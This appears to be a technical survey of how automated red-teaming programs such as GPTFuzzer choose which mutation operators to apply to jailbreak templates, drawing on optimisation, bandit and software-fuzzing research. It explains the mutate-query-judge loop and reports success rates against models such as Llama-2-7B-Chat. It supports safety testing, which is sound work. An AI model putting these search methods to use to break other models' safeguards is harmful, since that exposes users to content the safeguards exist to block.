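# Adaptive Operator Selection and the Design of Automated Red-Teaming Searches

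## How automated red-teaming became a problem of choosing operators

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately looking for inputs that make it fail, so that its developers learn of the failures before users or attackers do. A failure may be a harmful answer that the model should have refused, or a plain mistake. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, searched for wrong reasoning, failures to follow instructions and misuse of tools. People first did this by hand, writing prompts and sharing the ones that worked. Handwritten prompts take skill and time, and they can stop working when a model is updated. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, found that a prompt that got past the refusals of an older version of ChatGPT failed on the updated version, but worked on both once they added new text at the start. Training a model against known prompts does not necessarily protect it against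 variations of them, which a program can produce far faster than a person can.

Automated red-teaming uses a program that transforms existing prompts, sends the results to the model and records which ones cause a failure. Each kind of transformation, such as rephrasing, translation or setting the request inside a role-play, is an *operator*. The operators available to a search form its *operator set*, and the part of the program that decides which to apply next is the *scheduler*. The simplest scheduler, *random choice*, picks every operator with equal probability, regardless of earlier results. Other schedulers record what each operator has achieved and adjust their choices accordingly. Researchers in optimisation, the study of how to search for good solutions to a problem, have worked on such schedulers since the 1980s, mostly for problems unrelated to language.

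### One pass through the loop

Yu and colleagues based their program, GPTFuzzer, on fuzzing, a way of testing software in which one program repeatedly feeds altered inputs to another and checks for crashes. GPTFuzzer alters templates, which are texts with a gap where any question can be inserted. It starts with 77 templates written by people. The questions are 100 requests that a model should refuse. A *behaviour* is a request of this kind, or a forbidden outcome that a red team tries to bring about.

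On each pass, the program chooses a template from the pool, picks one of five operators, and has a language model (ChatGPT in the experiments) apply it. One operator writes a new template in the same style but with a different scenario, and another merges two templates. The other three add material at the beginning, condense the text, or reword it while keeping the meaning. The program uses a language model because the random edits that software fuzzers make to raw data would turn a sentence into gibberish. The model samples its wording, so the same operator gives a different result each time, even on the same template. Anyone who wants to learn a schedule therefore gets only weak evidence of an operator's worth from a single trial.

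Next the program inserts a question into the gap in the new template and sends the whole prompt to the *target*, which is the model under test and any defences around it. A *judge* then decides whether the response counts as a failure. Yu and colleagues sorted responses into four kinds. In a full refusal, the target declines. In a partial refusal, it plays the role that the prompt assigns but withholds the forbidden content. In partial compliance, it supplies the content with a warning, and in full compliance, it does so without one. Both kinds of compliance count as failures. To sort responses at scale, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model well suited to classifying text, on ChatGPT responses that they had labelled by hand.

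Finally, if the template succeeded, the program adds it to the pool, where it can serve as a starting point later. Otherwise, the program discards it. The loop repeats until the program reaches its query limit.

### Three decisions that look alike

The loop involves three choices: which prompt to start from, which operator to apply to it, and which result to keep. These are easy to confuse because the same success signal informs all three, and the same algorithms can pick both start prompts and operators. Many of those algorithms come from the study of *bandits*, which are models of repeated choice among options with unknown rewards, where the chooser sees only the reward of the option it took.

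GPTFuzzer learns which prompt template to start from. It arranges its templates in a tree, with the human-written ones at the top and each new template under its parent. It walks down the tree, at each fork preferring the branch with the best record but giving some extra weight to neglected ones. Sometimes it stops partway so that older templates get another turn, and it gives less reward for successes deep in the tree so that one lineage does not use up the whole budget. Yu and colleagues describe no comparable rule for choosing operators, so their results are not evidence for adaptive operator scheduling. When they replaced the tree search with a random choice of starting template, the share of questions that the best single template broke on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 60% to 37%, a large effect that comes from how templates are selected.

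GPTFuzzer has a lenient rule for keeping templates. A template tested on all 100 questions enters the pool if it succeeds on at least one. For an experiment on three models at once, Yu and colleagues tightened the rule and admitted only templates that succeeded on all three models. The rule determines which prompts the operators work on later, so a good operator will look poor if it keeps receiving poor prompts.

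*TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept the loop but used separate learners to choose start prompts and operators. A bandit picks the template, and Q-learning, which keeps a table of expected rewards for each action in each situation, picks the operator. The situation here is the human-written template from which the current one descends, so the table can record that merging works well on descendants of one template and shortening on descendants of another. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) applies operators to the chat template, the markers around a user's message. It borrows the tree search for choosing start prompts and picks operators by roulette-wheel selection, which gives operators with better records a higher chance of being chosen.

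Other schedulers are simpler. Khandelwal used an epsilon-greedy rule. Four times out of five, the program repeats the operator with the best record for the current task category, and otherwise it picks one at random. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses no mutation and instead orders a fixed library of 30 complete attacks. One of its schedulers, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each attack, draws a value from each range and tries the attacks in descending order of the draws. Some teams may not have found the scheduler that suits their setting. Khandelwal, for example, tested only one value for the random share, one in five.

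### From genetic algorithms to bandits

The question of which operator to apply arose with genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, apply operators to some of them to produce offspring, and replace worse candidates with better ones. Someone has to set the probability of applying each operator. According to *Directly Related GA Techniques*, a University of Málaga text on the early work, Kenneth De Jong found robust settings by hand in 1975, and John Grefenstette improved on them in 1986 by using one genetic algorithm to tune another. Both had studied only two operators, on bit strings. Lawrence Davis wanted to use other operators for other kinds of problems, for which no one had tuned the probabilities, and in 1989 he proposed adjusting them automatically during the run.

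Davis's algorithm also had five operators, two that combine parents and three that alter a single one. When an operator produced a candidate better than any so far, it earned credit for the size of the improvement. Part of that credit went to the operators that had made the candidate's parents and grandparents, on the reasoning that they had contributed to the success. Periodically, the algorithm moved a fixed share of the total probability toward the operators with the most credit. Resnik noted in a Usenet post describing the method that each operator had one probability for the entire population. This is coarser than the approach of Goel and colleagues, who keep a table for each original template.

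On Davis's test problem, the adaptive probabilities did slightly worse than a carefully designed schedule, but the user didn't have to design one. The setting that controlled how parents were chosen mattered most, more than any operator probability. GPTFuzzer's results for start prompts are at least consistent with this.

In *Adaptive Operator Selection with Dynamic Multi-Armed Bandits*, DaCosta, Fialho and colleagues (2008) name Davis's procedure as the first example of *adaptive operator selection*, which changes operator probabilities during a search according to how the operators have performed. In *An Experimental Study of Adaptive Control for Evolutionary Algorithms*, di Tollo, Lardeux and colleagues (2014) contrast it with the static alternative, in which the probabilities stay the same throughout the run.

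Such methods have two parts. *Credit assignment* turns the outcome of a search step into a reward for the operator or operators that produced it. The *selection rule* uses accumulated rewards to choose the next operator. In Davis's method, passing credit back to the parents is credit assignment, and the periodic shift of probability is the selection rule. Fialho, Da Costa and colleagues pointed out in *Extreme Value Based Adaptive Operator Selection* (2008) that the two parts have to suit each other. If the reward reflects only immediate gains, the selection rule must keep trying operators whose current gains are low, since they may produce larger gains later.

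Researchers working on scheduling and timetabling reached much the same problem. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for building or improving a solution. In the early 2000s, Cowling, Kendall and Soubeiga wrote programs that chose among simple heuristics while scheduling a sales summit. They called these "heuristics to choose heuristics", or hyper-heuristics. Burke, Hyde and colleagues trace the word to a 1997 work on automated theorem proving and treat the later use as independent; the practice of combining scheduling rules goes back to the early 1960s. A *selection hyper-heuristic* chooses among given lower-level heuristics. It is typically given only the number of heuristics, whether to maximise or minimise, and the score of a solution. Designers withhold everything else so that the same chooser will work on different problems. The equivalent in red-teaming would be a scheduler that never reads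 a prompt. Cowling and colleagues also paired each way of choosing a heuristic with a separate rule for accepting either all results or only improvements, whereas red-teaming papers tend to combine these two decisions.

DaCosta and colleagues brought bandit algorithms to operator selection. A search must spend some trials on operators that look weak, in case they are not, and those trials can't go to the operator that looks best. Bandit theory deals with this tradeoff, but the standard theory assumes that each option's reward stays the same over time, and in a search the best operator changes. Fialho and colleagues showed this on a toy problem in which the search starts from a string of 10,000 zeros and has to turn every bit into a one. With fifty offspring per step, flipping five random bits gains the most until about 6,580 bits are right. Flipping three is best from there to 8,400, and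 flipping one is best above about 8,600, because by then a larger change mostly spoils bits that were already correct. To handle such changes, DaCosta and colleagues added a statistical test for sudden shifts in the rewards and erased the bandit's record whenever the test detected one.

Fialho, Da Costa and colleagues (2010) followed this up in *Analyzing bandit-based adaptive operator selection mechanisms*. In *Toward comparison-based adaptive operator selection*, Fialho, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010) moved toward rewards based on comparing results. Many more methods have appeared since. In *Unified Framework for the Adaptive Operator Selection of Discrete Parameters*, Sharma, López-Ibáñez and Kazakov (2020) split credit assignment and operator selection into five parts and estimated that recombining them would give more than 5,000 new methods. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Automated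 Operator Portfolio for Constrained Multi-objective Optimization*, Shao, Tian and colleagues (2026) still divide the field into credit assignment and selection, although their own scheduler is a neural network that sets what proportion of the offspring each operator should produce.

### What changes when the candidates are prompts

Evaluating a string of bits takes very little compute. The fastest runs that Fialho and colleagues report needed about 5,500 generations of fifty offspring, or more than 270,000 evaluations. A query to a commercial model costs money, and sending too many in quick succession may get the tester blocked. Goel and colleagues allowed their search 4,000 queries for 200 behaviours in their main experiments, or twenty per behaviour. A scheduler that needs thousands of trials to identify the better operators would use up its queries before it became useful.

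Success can also be too rare to learn much from. When Yu and colleagues tried all 77 handwritten templates with all 100 questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fewer than one template per question worked on average. That is an *attack success rate* of about 1.2%, measured as a share of attempts (some papers use the share of behaviours instead). At that rate, a scheduler that tried each of five operators ten times would more likely than not see no successes, and so have no grounds for preferring any of them. Success can also be too common, as on Vicuna-7B, a much more compliant model, where the same templates worked about three times in four.

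The judge's errors also distort the rewards that operators receive. Yu and colleagues' RoBERTa model classified 96% of held-out responses correctly and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless ones, against 8% for GPT-4. If a target truly fails once in 100 attempts, then over 1,000 attempts such a judge would catch about nine of the ten real failures and wrongly flag about 27 harmless responses. Roughly three in four rewards would go to operators that had not earned them. The error rates come from ChatGPT's responses and may be lower on a target that refuses more bluntly, but when real failures are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can produce more false rewards than real ones. Adding judges does not remove the problem. Khandelwal wrote down the correct behaviour for every prompt in advance, and a panel of three judges still split on five of the 15 prompts that tested instruction-following.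 According to *Directly Related GA Techniques*, Davis's method would not apply as it stands to problems with noisy evaluation, and prompt search is clearly such a problem.

In the bit-flipping problem, the best operator changes as the search progresses, even though the problem itself is fixed. In red-teaming, the problem can change too, because providers update their models, as the stale ChatGPT prompt showed, and add or replace defences. According to *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, an attack that succeeds against one model and defence may fail against another. A scheduler that relies on last month's results may therefore try the wrong operators first.

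Optimisation and red-teaming differ most deeply in their aims. The aim of optimisation is usually to find one best solution, and its researchers value diversity largely because, as di Tollo and colleagues explain, a population that becomes uniform too early gets stuck. A red team wants diversity for its own sake, because developers learn almost nothing from the fiftieth prompt that exploits a known weakness. A group of successful attacks on the same weakness is a *failure cluster*, and a search suffers *coverage collapse* when it narrows to a few clusters while its success rate stays high or rises. Goel and colleagues found a form of this in GPTFuzzer, whose templates often broke the same questions and left the harder ones alone. Their own program drops each question from the list once it has been broken. Rewarding a scheduler only for success encourages further narrowing, since the easiest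 way to earn the reward is to repeat a kind of attack that has already worked.

So a designer cannot take a method from the optimisation literature unchanged, and has several decisions to make, each depending on the one before. The first is whether to learn a schedule at all, since choosing operators at random adds no overhead. A designer who decides to learn one has to define the reward next, because no selection rule can do better than the credit it receives, and then choose the selection rule, considering how learned schedulers have compared with random choice on real targets. The designer then needs a way to keep the search broad. Once a broad search stops finding anything new, reordering the same operators will not help much, and the operator set has to grow. The last step is to test whether the scheduler made the difference, or whether the start prompts and the rule for keeping results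 did.

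## Deciding whether to learn a schedule: the record in optimisation and software fuzzing

### The most a schedule can gain

Random choice uses each operator equally often, so its long-run success rate is the average of the operators' rates. A scheduler that used only the best operator from the start would succeed at that operator's rate. If the rates stay constant during the search and every success counts the same, learning can therefore multiply the success rate of random choice by at most the best rate divided by the average.

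Suppose a red team has ten operators, and nine of them succeed on 2% of calls and one on 10%. Random choice then succeeds on 2.8% of calls on average, so the most any selection rule can achieve is about 3.6 times that rate. If the ten operators' success rates are instead spread evenly between 4% and 6%, the average is 5% and the most any rule can achieve is 1.2 times that.

The scheduler also has to pay to find out which operator is best. The standard formula for comparing two success rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, gives the number of calls that each operator needs:

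$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 10% rate takes roughly 130 calls per operator. Distinguishing 4% from 6% takes about 1,860, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The table applies both cases to Goel and colleagues' budget of 4,000 queries.

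| | Nine operators at 2%, one at 10% | Ten operators between 4% and 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling relative to random choice | 3.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Calls to test all ten operators | about 1,340 | about 18,600 |
| Expected successes in 4,000 calls, random choice | 112 | 200 |
| Expected successes in 4,000 calls, best operator only | 400 | 240 |

In the first case, a team could test every operator and then use only the one that did best. The test would yield about 38 successes. If it identified the right operator, the remaining 2,660 calls would yield about 266 more, for a total near 300. In the second case, the test would need more than four times the whole budget to gain at most 40 extra successes.

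A bandit does not have to wait for a significant result, though. The significance calculation measures how many calls it takes to know which operator is best, but a search can benefit from a good guess before then. In the first case, after 30 calls to each operator, too few for a significant result, the 10% operator already leads all the others outright about six times in ten. A scheduler that stayed with the leader from then on would average about 7%, two and a half times the rate of random choice, even if it lost every tie.

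The true success rates aren't known in advance, so a designer has to estimate the ceiling from a pilot run, and a small pilot overestimates it. If ten operators all succeed 5% of the time and the pilot calls each one 30 times, the highest observed rate will average about 12%. The estimated ceiling is then about a 2.3-fold improvement, even though the operators are equally good and a learned schedule would gain nothing.

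The ceiling can also be too low. If the best operator changes during the search, as in the bit-flipping problem, a schedule that switches at the right time can beat every single operator. Choosing operators by prompt can do the same if the best operator depends on the prompt, which is why Goel and colleagues keep separate tables. Optimisation researchers have been collecting evidence for longer than red teams have on how often real searches offer such gains.

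### Random variation as the benchmark

Much of the older evidence for adaptive methods compares them with a search whose settings never change. Karafotias, Hoogendoorn and Eiben (2013) criticised this comparison in *Why parameter control mechanisms should be benchmarked against random variation*. Two decades of research had produced many examples of an evolutionary algorithm performing better when it adjusted its parameters during the run than when it kept them fixed, but very few researchers had asked why. The adjustment rule might have learned something, or using several different values might have been enough, however they were chosen.

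Karafotias and colleagues varied the parameters at random during each run to test whether this alone improved on fixed values. Based on the results, they recommended random variation as a standard benchmark for any new control mechanism.

On some problems, a search needs more than one operator to succeed. Lehre and Özcan constructed one such problem, GapPath, which requires both an operator that flips one bit and an operator that flips two. An adaptive scheduler would beat either operator alone on GapPath, but so would choosing between them at random. Likewise, if a red-teaming scheduler outperforms rephrasing alone or translation alone, this shows only that mixing operators helps. To show that learning helps, the scheduler has to beat a random mixture of the same operators.

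### Twenty-five adaptive searches with the learning switched off

The largest test of learned against random operator choice concerns adaptive large neighbourhood search. Ropke and Pisinger introduced this method in 2006, and researchers now use it widely for routing and scheduling. On each iteration, a destroy operator removes part of the current solution and a repair operator rebuilds it. For a delivery company, the destroy operator might take a third of the customers off their routes, and the repair operator might put each one back where the detour is shortest. The method usually has several operators of each kind and learns which to use more often.

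The search picks operators by roulette wheel, in proportion to weights that it updates after a fixed number of iterations:

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-r)\,w_{\text{old}} + r\,\frac{\pi}{\theta}$$

Here $\pi$ is the score the operator earned in those iterations, $\theta$ is the number of times the search used it, and $r$ controls how fast the weights respond. Setting $r$ to zero freezes the weights. They usually start out equal, so the search then picks operators at random and is otherwise unchanged.

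Turkeš, Sörensen and colleagues (2019) measured what the learning contributes in *Meta-analysis of metaheuristics*. They found 134 studies, of which 63 met their criteria. According to the accompanying data article, *Data for a meta-analysis of the adaptive layer* (2020), a study had to describe its weight updates in enough detail, use a roulette wheel, and have a parameter that could turn the learning off. They asked the researchers behind the eligible studies for results with and without the learning, and obtained them for 25 implementations.

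On average, learning improved the objective by 0.14%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.22%. A set of delivery routes that cost 10,000 euros under random choice would cost about 9,986 euros under adaptive choice. The interval excludes zero, so the average effect is probably real, but it is tiny. Turkeš and colleagues concluded that learning adds considerable complexity and that they could recommend it only in very specific situations.

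One of the underlying studies, on planning routes for trucks that carry full loads, shows how noisy such comparisons can be. It compared versions with and without learning on three problem instances, with ten runs each. Learning made the result 0.39% worse on the first instance, 0.16% worse on the second and 0.30% better on the third. The average was 0.08% worse, with an interval from 0.48% worse to 0.32% better. If the team had tested only the third instance, it could have reported that learning helped.

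The meta-analysis gave more weight to studies with many instances and consistent effects, which is sensible for estimating an average but means that a study with a large, erratic gain counts for little. In Turkeš and colleagues' worked example, one made-up study shows a steady gain of 1.00% and another shows an average gain of 1.97%, almost all from one instance. The combined estimate is 1.03%. So the 0.14% describes the typical implementation, and some implementations can differ greatly from it.

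*Runtime-Sensitive Learned Operator Selection in ALNS* (Dudel, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis recorded gains of 15.46% for a method by Thomas and Schaus and 6.54% for a course-timetabling method by Kiefer and colleagues. Both methods had unusually many operators. Thomas and Schaus used 30 destroy and 36 repair operators because they wanted a general-purpose solver that would work on problems they had not seen. Kiefer and colleagues used 10 destroy and 8 repair operators.

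Both studies also considered running time when rewarding operators. In *Revisiting the Self-Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2018), Thomas and Schaus recommend their update rule especially for operators with unequal running times. They stopped each run after 240 seconds, while Kiefer and colleagues stopped theirs after 480. Under a time limit, a scheduler that avoids slow operators completes more iterations than random choice does, in addition to choosing better operators.

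The only two outliers share both features, so we can't tell how much each feature contributed. But it is easy to see how the size of the operator set could affect the ceiling. A specialist who knows the problem will usually discard weak operators before the search starts, so the remaining ones perform similarly and there is little left to learn. A general-purpose set includes many operators that don't suit the problem, which lowers the average and raises the ceiling. A red team with a large library of transformations and an unfamiliar target is closer to the general-purpose case, while one that has already pruned its library on the same target is closer to the specialist's.

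### Experiments from 2026

Dudel ran one of the few recent comparisons that include choosing operators at random. The task was to plan delivery routes for 100 to 400 customers, with seven repair operators. Dudel measured the computing time needed to get within 5% of the best known solution, and extrapolated for runs that never got there. Averaged over nine instances, random choice took 2.85% longer than classic adaptive selection, a difference well within chance (p = 0.79). Random choice took 21% longer on one instance and 23% less time on another.

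The classic scheduler did end with slightly better routes, on average 3.2% from the best known solution after 2,000 iterations, against 3.8% for random choice. But those iterations took about 35% more computing time, because the scheduler favoured an operator that often found improvements but was extremely slow. When Dudel reduced the rewards of slow operators, the search reached the 5% mark in about 62% less time than random choice. A scheduler that counts successes and ignores computing time could, in the same way, favour a prompt operator that calls a language model several times for each rewrite.

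Pruning by hand worked even better. The classic scheduler needed 89% less time with four hand-picked repair operators than with all seven. Dudel also trained a neural network to choose operators, in runs that lasted between 24 and 92 hours. The network matched the best of the other methods, but it ended up choosing the same operator almost every time. When one operator is that much better than the rest, a short trial of each operator on its own would find it in far less computing time.

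*A Two-Stage Optimization Framework for Real-World Large-Scale University Course Timetabling* (Liu, Wei and Li, 2026) reports the clearest gain over random choice. The search used four destroy operators to repair clashes in a real university's draft timetable of 8,015 events. The operators differed in how much of the timetable they reopened, from a single teaching session to a whole cluster of conflicting courses. Over ten runs of 200 iterations, choosing operators with equal probability left an average of 1,496 conflicts and adapting the probabilities left 1,433, a reduction of 4.2% that was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.049). After the same final clean-up step for both versions, the averages were 29.4 and 18.5 conflicts, a reduction of 37% (p = 0.014).

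This result suggests that a scheduler can help even in a short search, since each operator had only about 50 trials on average. However, it comes from a single timetable, and in five of the ten runs the version that was ahead before the clean-up stage was behind after it. The scheduler was rewarded for progress in the first stage, so it is not obvious why its advantage grew so much in the clean-up stage. The choice of operators also mattered more than the schedule. When Liu and colleagues removed the operator that reopens whole clusters and kept adaptive selection, the average rose from 1,433 conflicts to 1,606, an increase almost three times the difference that scheduling made.

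Molinghen, Delecluse and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search*, tested more schedulers on more problems. They compared two bandits and two deep reinforcement learning methods with random choice, a fixed rotation, and a rule that always picks the operator with the best average improvement per unit of time. No method was best on every problem, but the epsilon-greedy bandit was the most reliable.

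Epsilon-greedy ranked first on the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Learning had an obvious advantage there because the searches began with an empty tour. Operators that rearrange the tour had nothing to work on until it contained some cities, and the operator that inserts cities was useless once the tour was complete. Random choice kept applying both kinds at the wrong time. On car sequencing, where the task is to order cars on an assembly line so that no workstation is overloaded, random choice ranked second out of all the methods. Only a deep learning method beat it, and that method needed more than an hour to catch up.

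In these experiments, after an operator failed, the search excluded it until another operator had found an improvement, so even the random scheduler did not keep repeating a failed move. This simple rule may provide part of the benefit of a learned schedule. When Molinghen and colleagues tuned one of the deep learning methods with the simplest reward on two of the problems, the best setting they found made nearly 100% of its moves random, and so made almost no use of the learned policy.

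Many researchers have responded to the meta-analysis by designing more elaborate schedulers. Yu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *New Adaptive Mechanism for Large Neighborhood Search using Dual Actor-Critic*, trained one neural network to choose destroy operators and another to choose repair operators. Across two routing problems and three size classes, the average result ranged from 0.01% worse than classic adaptive selection to 0.49% better. The search took about twice as long, but both methods ran for the same number of iterations, so the classic method was not given the extra time to search further. The experiment also had no arm that chose operators at random, so it can show that the new mechanism beats the classic one, but not that either beats random selection.

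### Why simple learning can amount to random choice

These experiments don't show why learning so often achieves so little, but mathematicians have answered this exactly for a few simple problems. One is LeadingOnes, in which the score of a string of $n$ bits is the number of ones before the first zero, so 11010 scores 2. The search applies an operator to the current string and keeps the result only if the score rises.

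Suppose one operator flips a single random bit and another flips two. To raise the score, an operator must flip the first 0 in the string and leave the 1s before it unchanged. The one-bit operator does this with probability $1/n$. The two-bit operator has two chances to hit the first 0, but its other flip must land in the unsolved part of the string. If $x$ is the share of the string already solved, its probability of success is about $2(1-x)/n$. The two-bit operator is therefore twice as likely to succeed at the start. The two are equal at the halfway point, and after that the one-bit operator is better.

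The expected length of the search follows from these probabilities. Passing a given position takes, on average, one divided by the probability of success. About half the positions cost nothing, because the bit there already happens to be a one when the search reaches it. Random choice succeeds with the average of the two probabilities, $(1.5-x)/n$, and so it takes

$$\frac{n^2}{2}\int_0^1\frac{dx}{1.5-x}=\frac{\ln 3}{2}\,n^2\approx 0.549\,n^2$$

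steps. The one-bit operator alone takes $0.5n^2$. A schedule that uses the two-bit operator for the first half and the one-bit operator for the second takes $\frac{1+\ln 2}{4}n^2\approx 0.423n^2$, which is 23% less than random choice and 15% less than the best single operator. So here there is something worthwhile to learn.

Lissovoi, Oliveto and Warwicker (2018), in *Simple Hyper-heuristics Control the Neighbourhood Size of Randomised Local Search Optimally*, proved that several simple selection hyper-heuristics fail to learn the schedule. One of them, Random Gradient, picks an operator at random and keeps using it as long as it succeeds. Its expected running time is $0.549n^2$, the same as for random choice up to smaller terms, and worse than that of a search that never switches operators.

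This is because even the better operator rarely succeeds. On a 1,000-bit string, the one-bit operator succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. After a success, Random Gradient tries the same operator again, almost certainly fails, and goes back to choosing at random. Past success therefore influences only about one step in a thousand. An earlier analysis by Alanazi and Lehre found a similar result for a scheduler that adds and subtracts points for each operator. On LeadingOnes, and often on other problems, its running time grows at the same rate as with random choice.

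Lissovoi and colleagues repaired Random Gradient by making one change, which was to give each operator a *learning period* of $\tau$ tries. If the operator succeeds within the period, a new period starts with the same operator. Otherwise, the scheduler draws an operator at random. For the same 1,000-bit string and a period of 3,000 tries, at the success rates found at the start of the search, the one-bit operator would succeed about 20 times in a row before failing for a whole period, and the two-bit operator about 400 times. The better operator therefore gets nearly all the steps, although the scheduler keeps no scores and draws its operators with equal probability.

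With a suitable period, this method achieves the optimal $0.423n^2$. The period has to grow faster than $n$, so that a good operator rarely fails by bad luck, but stay below about half of $n\ln n$, or the search keeps using an operator too long after it has stopped being the best. Adding operators that flip more bits slows random choice, which wastes more steps on them, but speeds up the version with a learning period, which gains more operators suited to the early part of the search. This is consistent with the large operator sets of the two outliers in the meta-analysis.

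The same rule applies to the ten prompt operators from the start of this section, nine with a 2% success rate and one with 10%. If the scheduler drops an operator after a single failure, its long-run success rate is 2.9%, against 2.8% for random choice. The rate rises to about 4% if it waits for 20 failures in a row, and to nearly 8% if it waits for 50. A red-teaming scheduler that reacts to the last few results may therefore perform only about as well as random choice, even if its logs show the probabilities changing as though it were adapting.

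### Why no single learning period suits every search

In *How the Duration of the Learning Period Affects the Performance*, Lissovoi, Oliveto and Warwicker (2020) used two problems that need very different learning periods to prove that a long period is not always safe.

In the first, Ridge, the search starts from a string of zeros and has to turn the bits into ones strictly from left to right. The one-bit operator advances only by flipping the next zero, which happens with probability $1/n$. An operator that flips $k$ bits must flip exactly the next $k$ zeros, which is far less likely. The one-bit operator is therefore the best throughout, and takes about $n^2$ steps on its own. If a second operator is added and the learning period is much shorter than $n$, neither operator succeeds reliably within its period. The scheduler then divides its steps equally between them and takes $2n^2$ steps,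 which is exactly the ceiling for two operators when one of them almost never works. Once the period reaches about $n\ln n$, the search is as fast as with the one-bit operator alone.

The second problem, OneMax, is the bit-flipping task that Fialho and colleagues used, in which the order of the bits does not matter. A long period is harmful here because a poor operator succeeds often enough to keep its place. Suppose a string of 10,000 bits has about 300 zeros left. Flipping one random bit improves the string about 3% of the time. Flipping three improves it only about 0.27% of the time, since at least two of the three must be zeros. With a period of 10,000 tries, the three-bit operator still succeeds about 27 times per period on average, so it will almost never lose its place, even though the one-bit operator is eleven times as likely to succeed on each try.

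Lissovoi and colleagues show that on OneMax, a search with a period of $n$ or longer is slower than the one-bit operator alone, by a factor that grows without bound as $n$ increases. The best fixed period grows more slowly than the logarithm of $n$. For a string of 10,000 bits, that suggests a period of a handful of tries, whereas Ridge needs tens of thousands.

In both problems, the period has to be long enough for the good operator to succeed and short enough for the bad one to fail. The right length depends on the operators' success rates, which a designer rarely knows and which may change during the search. Lissovoi and colleagues therefore analysed a version that adjusts the period automatically. If an operator achieves a set number of improvements within its period, the period shrinks slightly, and if it falls short, the period grows by a larger amount. This version achieves the best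 possible order of running time on both problems. In experiments on sufficiently large strings, it beat every fixed period they tried.

For prompt search, this suggests defining a scheduler's memory in successes rather than queries. Ten queries may be enough to judge an operator on a compliant target, but they would provide almost no information on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The success rate can also fall during a single search, for example when a program removes the questions it has already broken and leaves the harder ones. A memory that was long enough at the start may be too short by the end. The theory also assumes that the search can measure every improvement without error. Because a judge makes mistakes, a red team probably needs an even longer memory.

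### Software fuzzing

Software fuzzers choose among operators much as a red team does, but with a much larger budget. AFL, a fuzzer that many later tools build on, has a stage called havoc that applies a random stack of small edits to an input, such as flipping bits, changing bytes, or deleting and copying blocks. AFL keeps the edited input if it makes the program under test run code that earlier inputs had not reached. A fuzzer can often test hundreds or thousands of inputs per second, so the 1,860 trials per operator that would take a red team far over budget may take only seconds. Fuzzing therefore ought to be the setting where learned schedules are most likely to help.

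The first results came from *MOPT* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2019), which adjusted the probabilities of AFL's operators with particle swarm optimisation, a method in which many candidate settings move toward the best ones found so far. On 13 programs, MOPT found 170% more vulnerabilities and 350% more crashes than AFL. However, it also includes a mode that skips AFL's slow, systematic pass over every input and goes directly to random edits, so the comparison with standard AFL does not isolate the effect of the schedule.

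In *One Fuzzing Strategy to Rule Them All*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave evidence that this difference matters. They found that havoc alone, with its ordinary random choices, reached more code than most of the specialised fuzzers they studied. When they gave havoc more time inside those fuzzers, most of them improved and the differences between them largely disappeared. They then added a bandit to choose how many edits to stack and which kind to use, which increased code coverage by 11.1% on average over ordinary havoc. Because the baseline was the same stage with random choices, this is better evidence for learning than MOPT's much larger figures.

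Jauernig, Jakobovic and colleagues (2023) wrote in *DARWIN* that earlier mutation schedulers either failed to show improvements under realistic conditions or required too much expert tuning. Their own scheduler evolves the operator probabilities during the run and adds no parameters for the user to set. It reached more code than AFL and MOPT and was the fastest to find 15 of 21 bugs in a standard benchmark. On widely used applications it found 20 distinct bugs, 66% more than AFL, although only one was new.

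*Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and tried to reproduce the claims of eight, including DARWIN. It could not fully reproduce those claims, and it found that fuzzing researchers widely neglected statistical tests. This does not show that mutation scheduling is useless, and the 11% from Wu and colleagues remains a plausible estimate of what it can add. But a fuzzer achieves that gain over millions of nearly free trials. A red team that pays for each of a few thousand queries should expect a smaller share of the maximum gain possible in its own setting.

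## Choosing what to reward

Several sensible formulas can turn the outcomes of calls into a reward, and they can rank the same two operators in opposite orders.

### Counting successes, averaging gains or taking the largest

Sharma and colleagues separate credit assignment into two steps: measuring how much better a new candidate is than a reference point, and combining those measurements into a reward for each operator. The usual reference point is the parent, the candidate that the operator changed. Suppose a template works on 60 of 100 questions and an operator turns it into one that works on 55. The new template's high score is due to the starting template, and the operator's gain counts as zero because the new template does worse than its parent. Davis used the best candidate so far as the reference, which rewards only candidates that beat it, and these become rarer as a search goes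 on.

Let $g_1,\dots,g_n$ be the gains from an operator's last $n$ uses, with zero for any result no better than its parent. If $k$ of the gains are above zero, the three simplest rewards are

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{k}{n},\qquad \text{mean gain}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i,\qquad \text{largest gain}=\max_i g_i.$$

Rewarding operators by success rate favours those that succeed often, even if each improvement is small. The mean gain also reflects how large the improvements are, while the largest gain depends only on an operator's best recent result.

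Suppose a judge scores responses from 0 for a flat refusal to 1 for full compliance. Over 100 calls each, operator A raises the score by 0.1 in 50 calls, and operator B raises it by 0.9 in two. A's mean gain is 50 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.05 and B's is 2 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.018, but B's largest gain is nine times A's.

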